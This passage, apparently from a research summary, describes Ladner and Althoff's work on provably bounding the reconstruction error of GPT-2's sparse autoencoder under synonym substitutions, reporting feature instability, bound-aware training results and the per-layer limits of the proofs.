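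‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

for every h in a set H around an input sentence, where H also covers versions of the sentence with synonyms. This is an ordinary verification problem for a network that computes the difference.

They first showed why such a proof is needed by replacing a single word with a synonym. In the worst layer, this changed most of the 20 strongest features of GPT-2's autoencoder, and the overlap (the number of shared features divided by the number in either set) fell to 0.27. They could prove a δ below 1 for an early layer, but the error was larger in later layers. Attacks also found larger errors there, so loose bounds were not the only cause.

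Training the autoencoder with the verifier's bounds reduced the proven error by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed active. Part of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of the single-synonym substitutions.

Each proof covers a single layer. Ladner and Althoff build the set H from the values that altered sentences produce at that layer, because they cannot yet propagate the whole set of inputs through the earlier layers. The proof bounds how far the replacement can differ from GPT-2 within H, but it does not establish what GPT-2 will answer.
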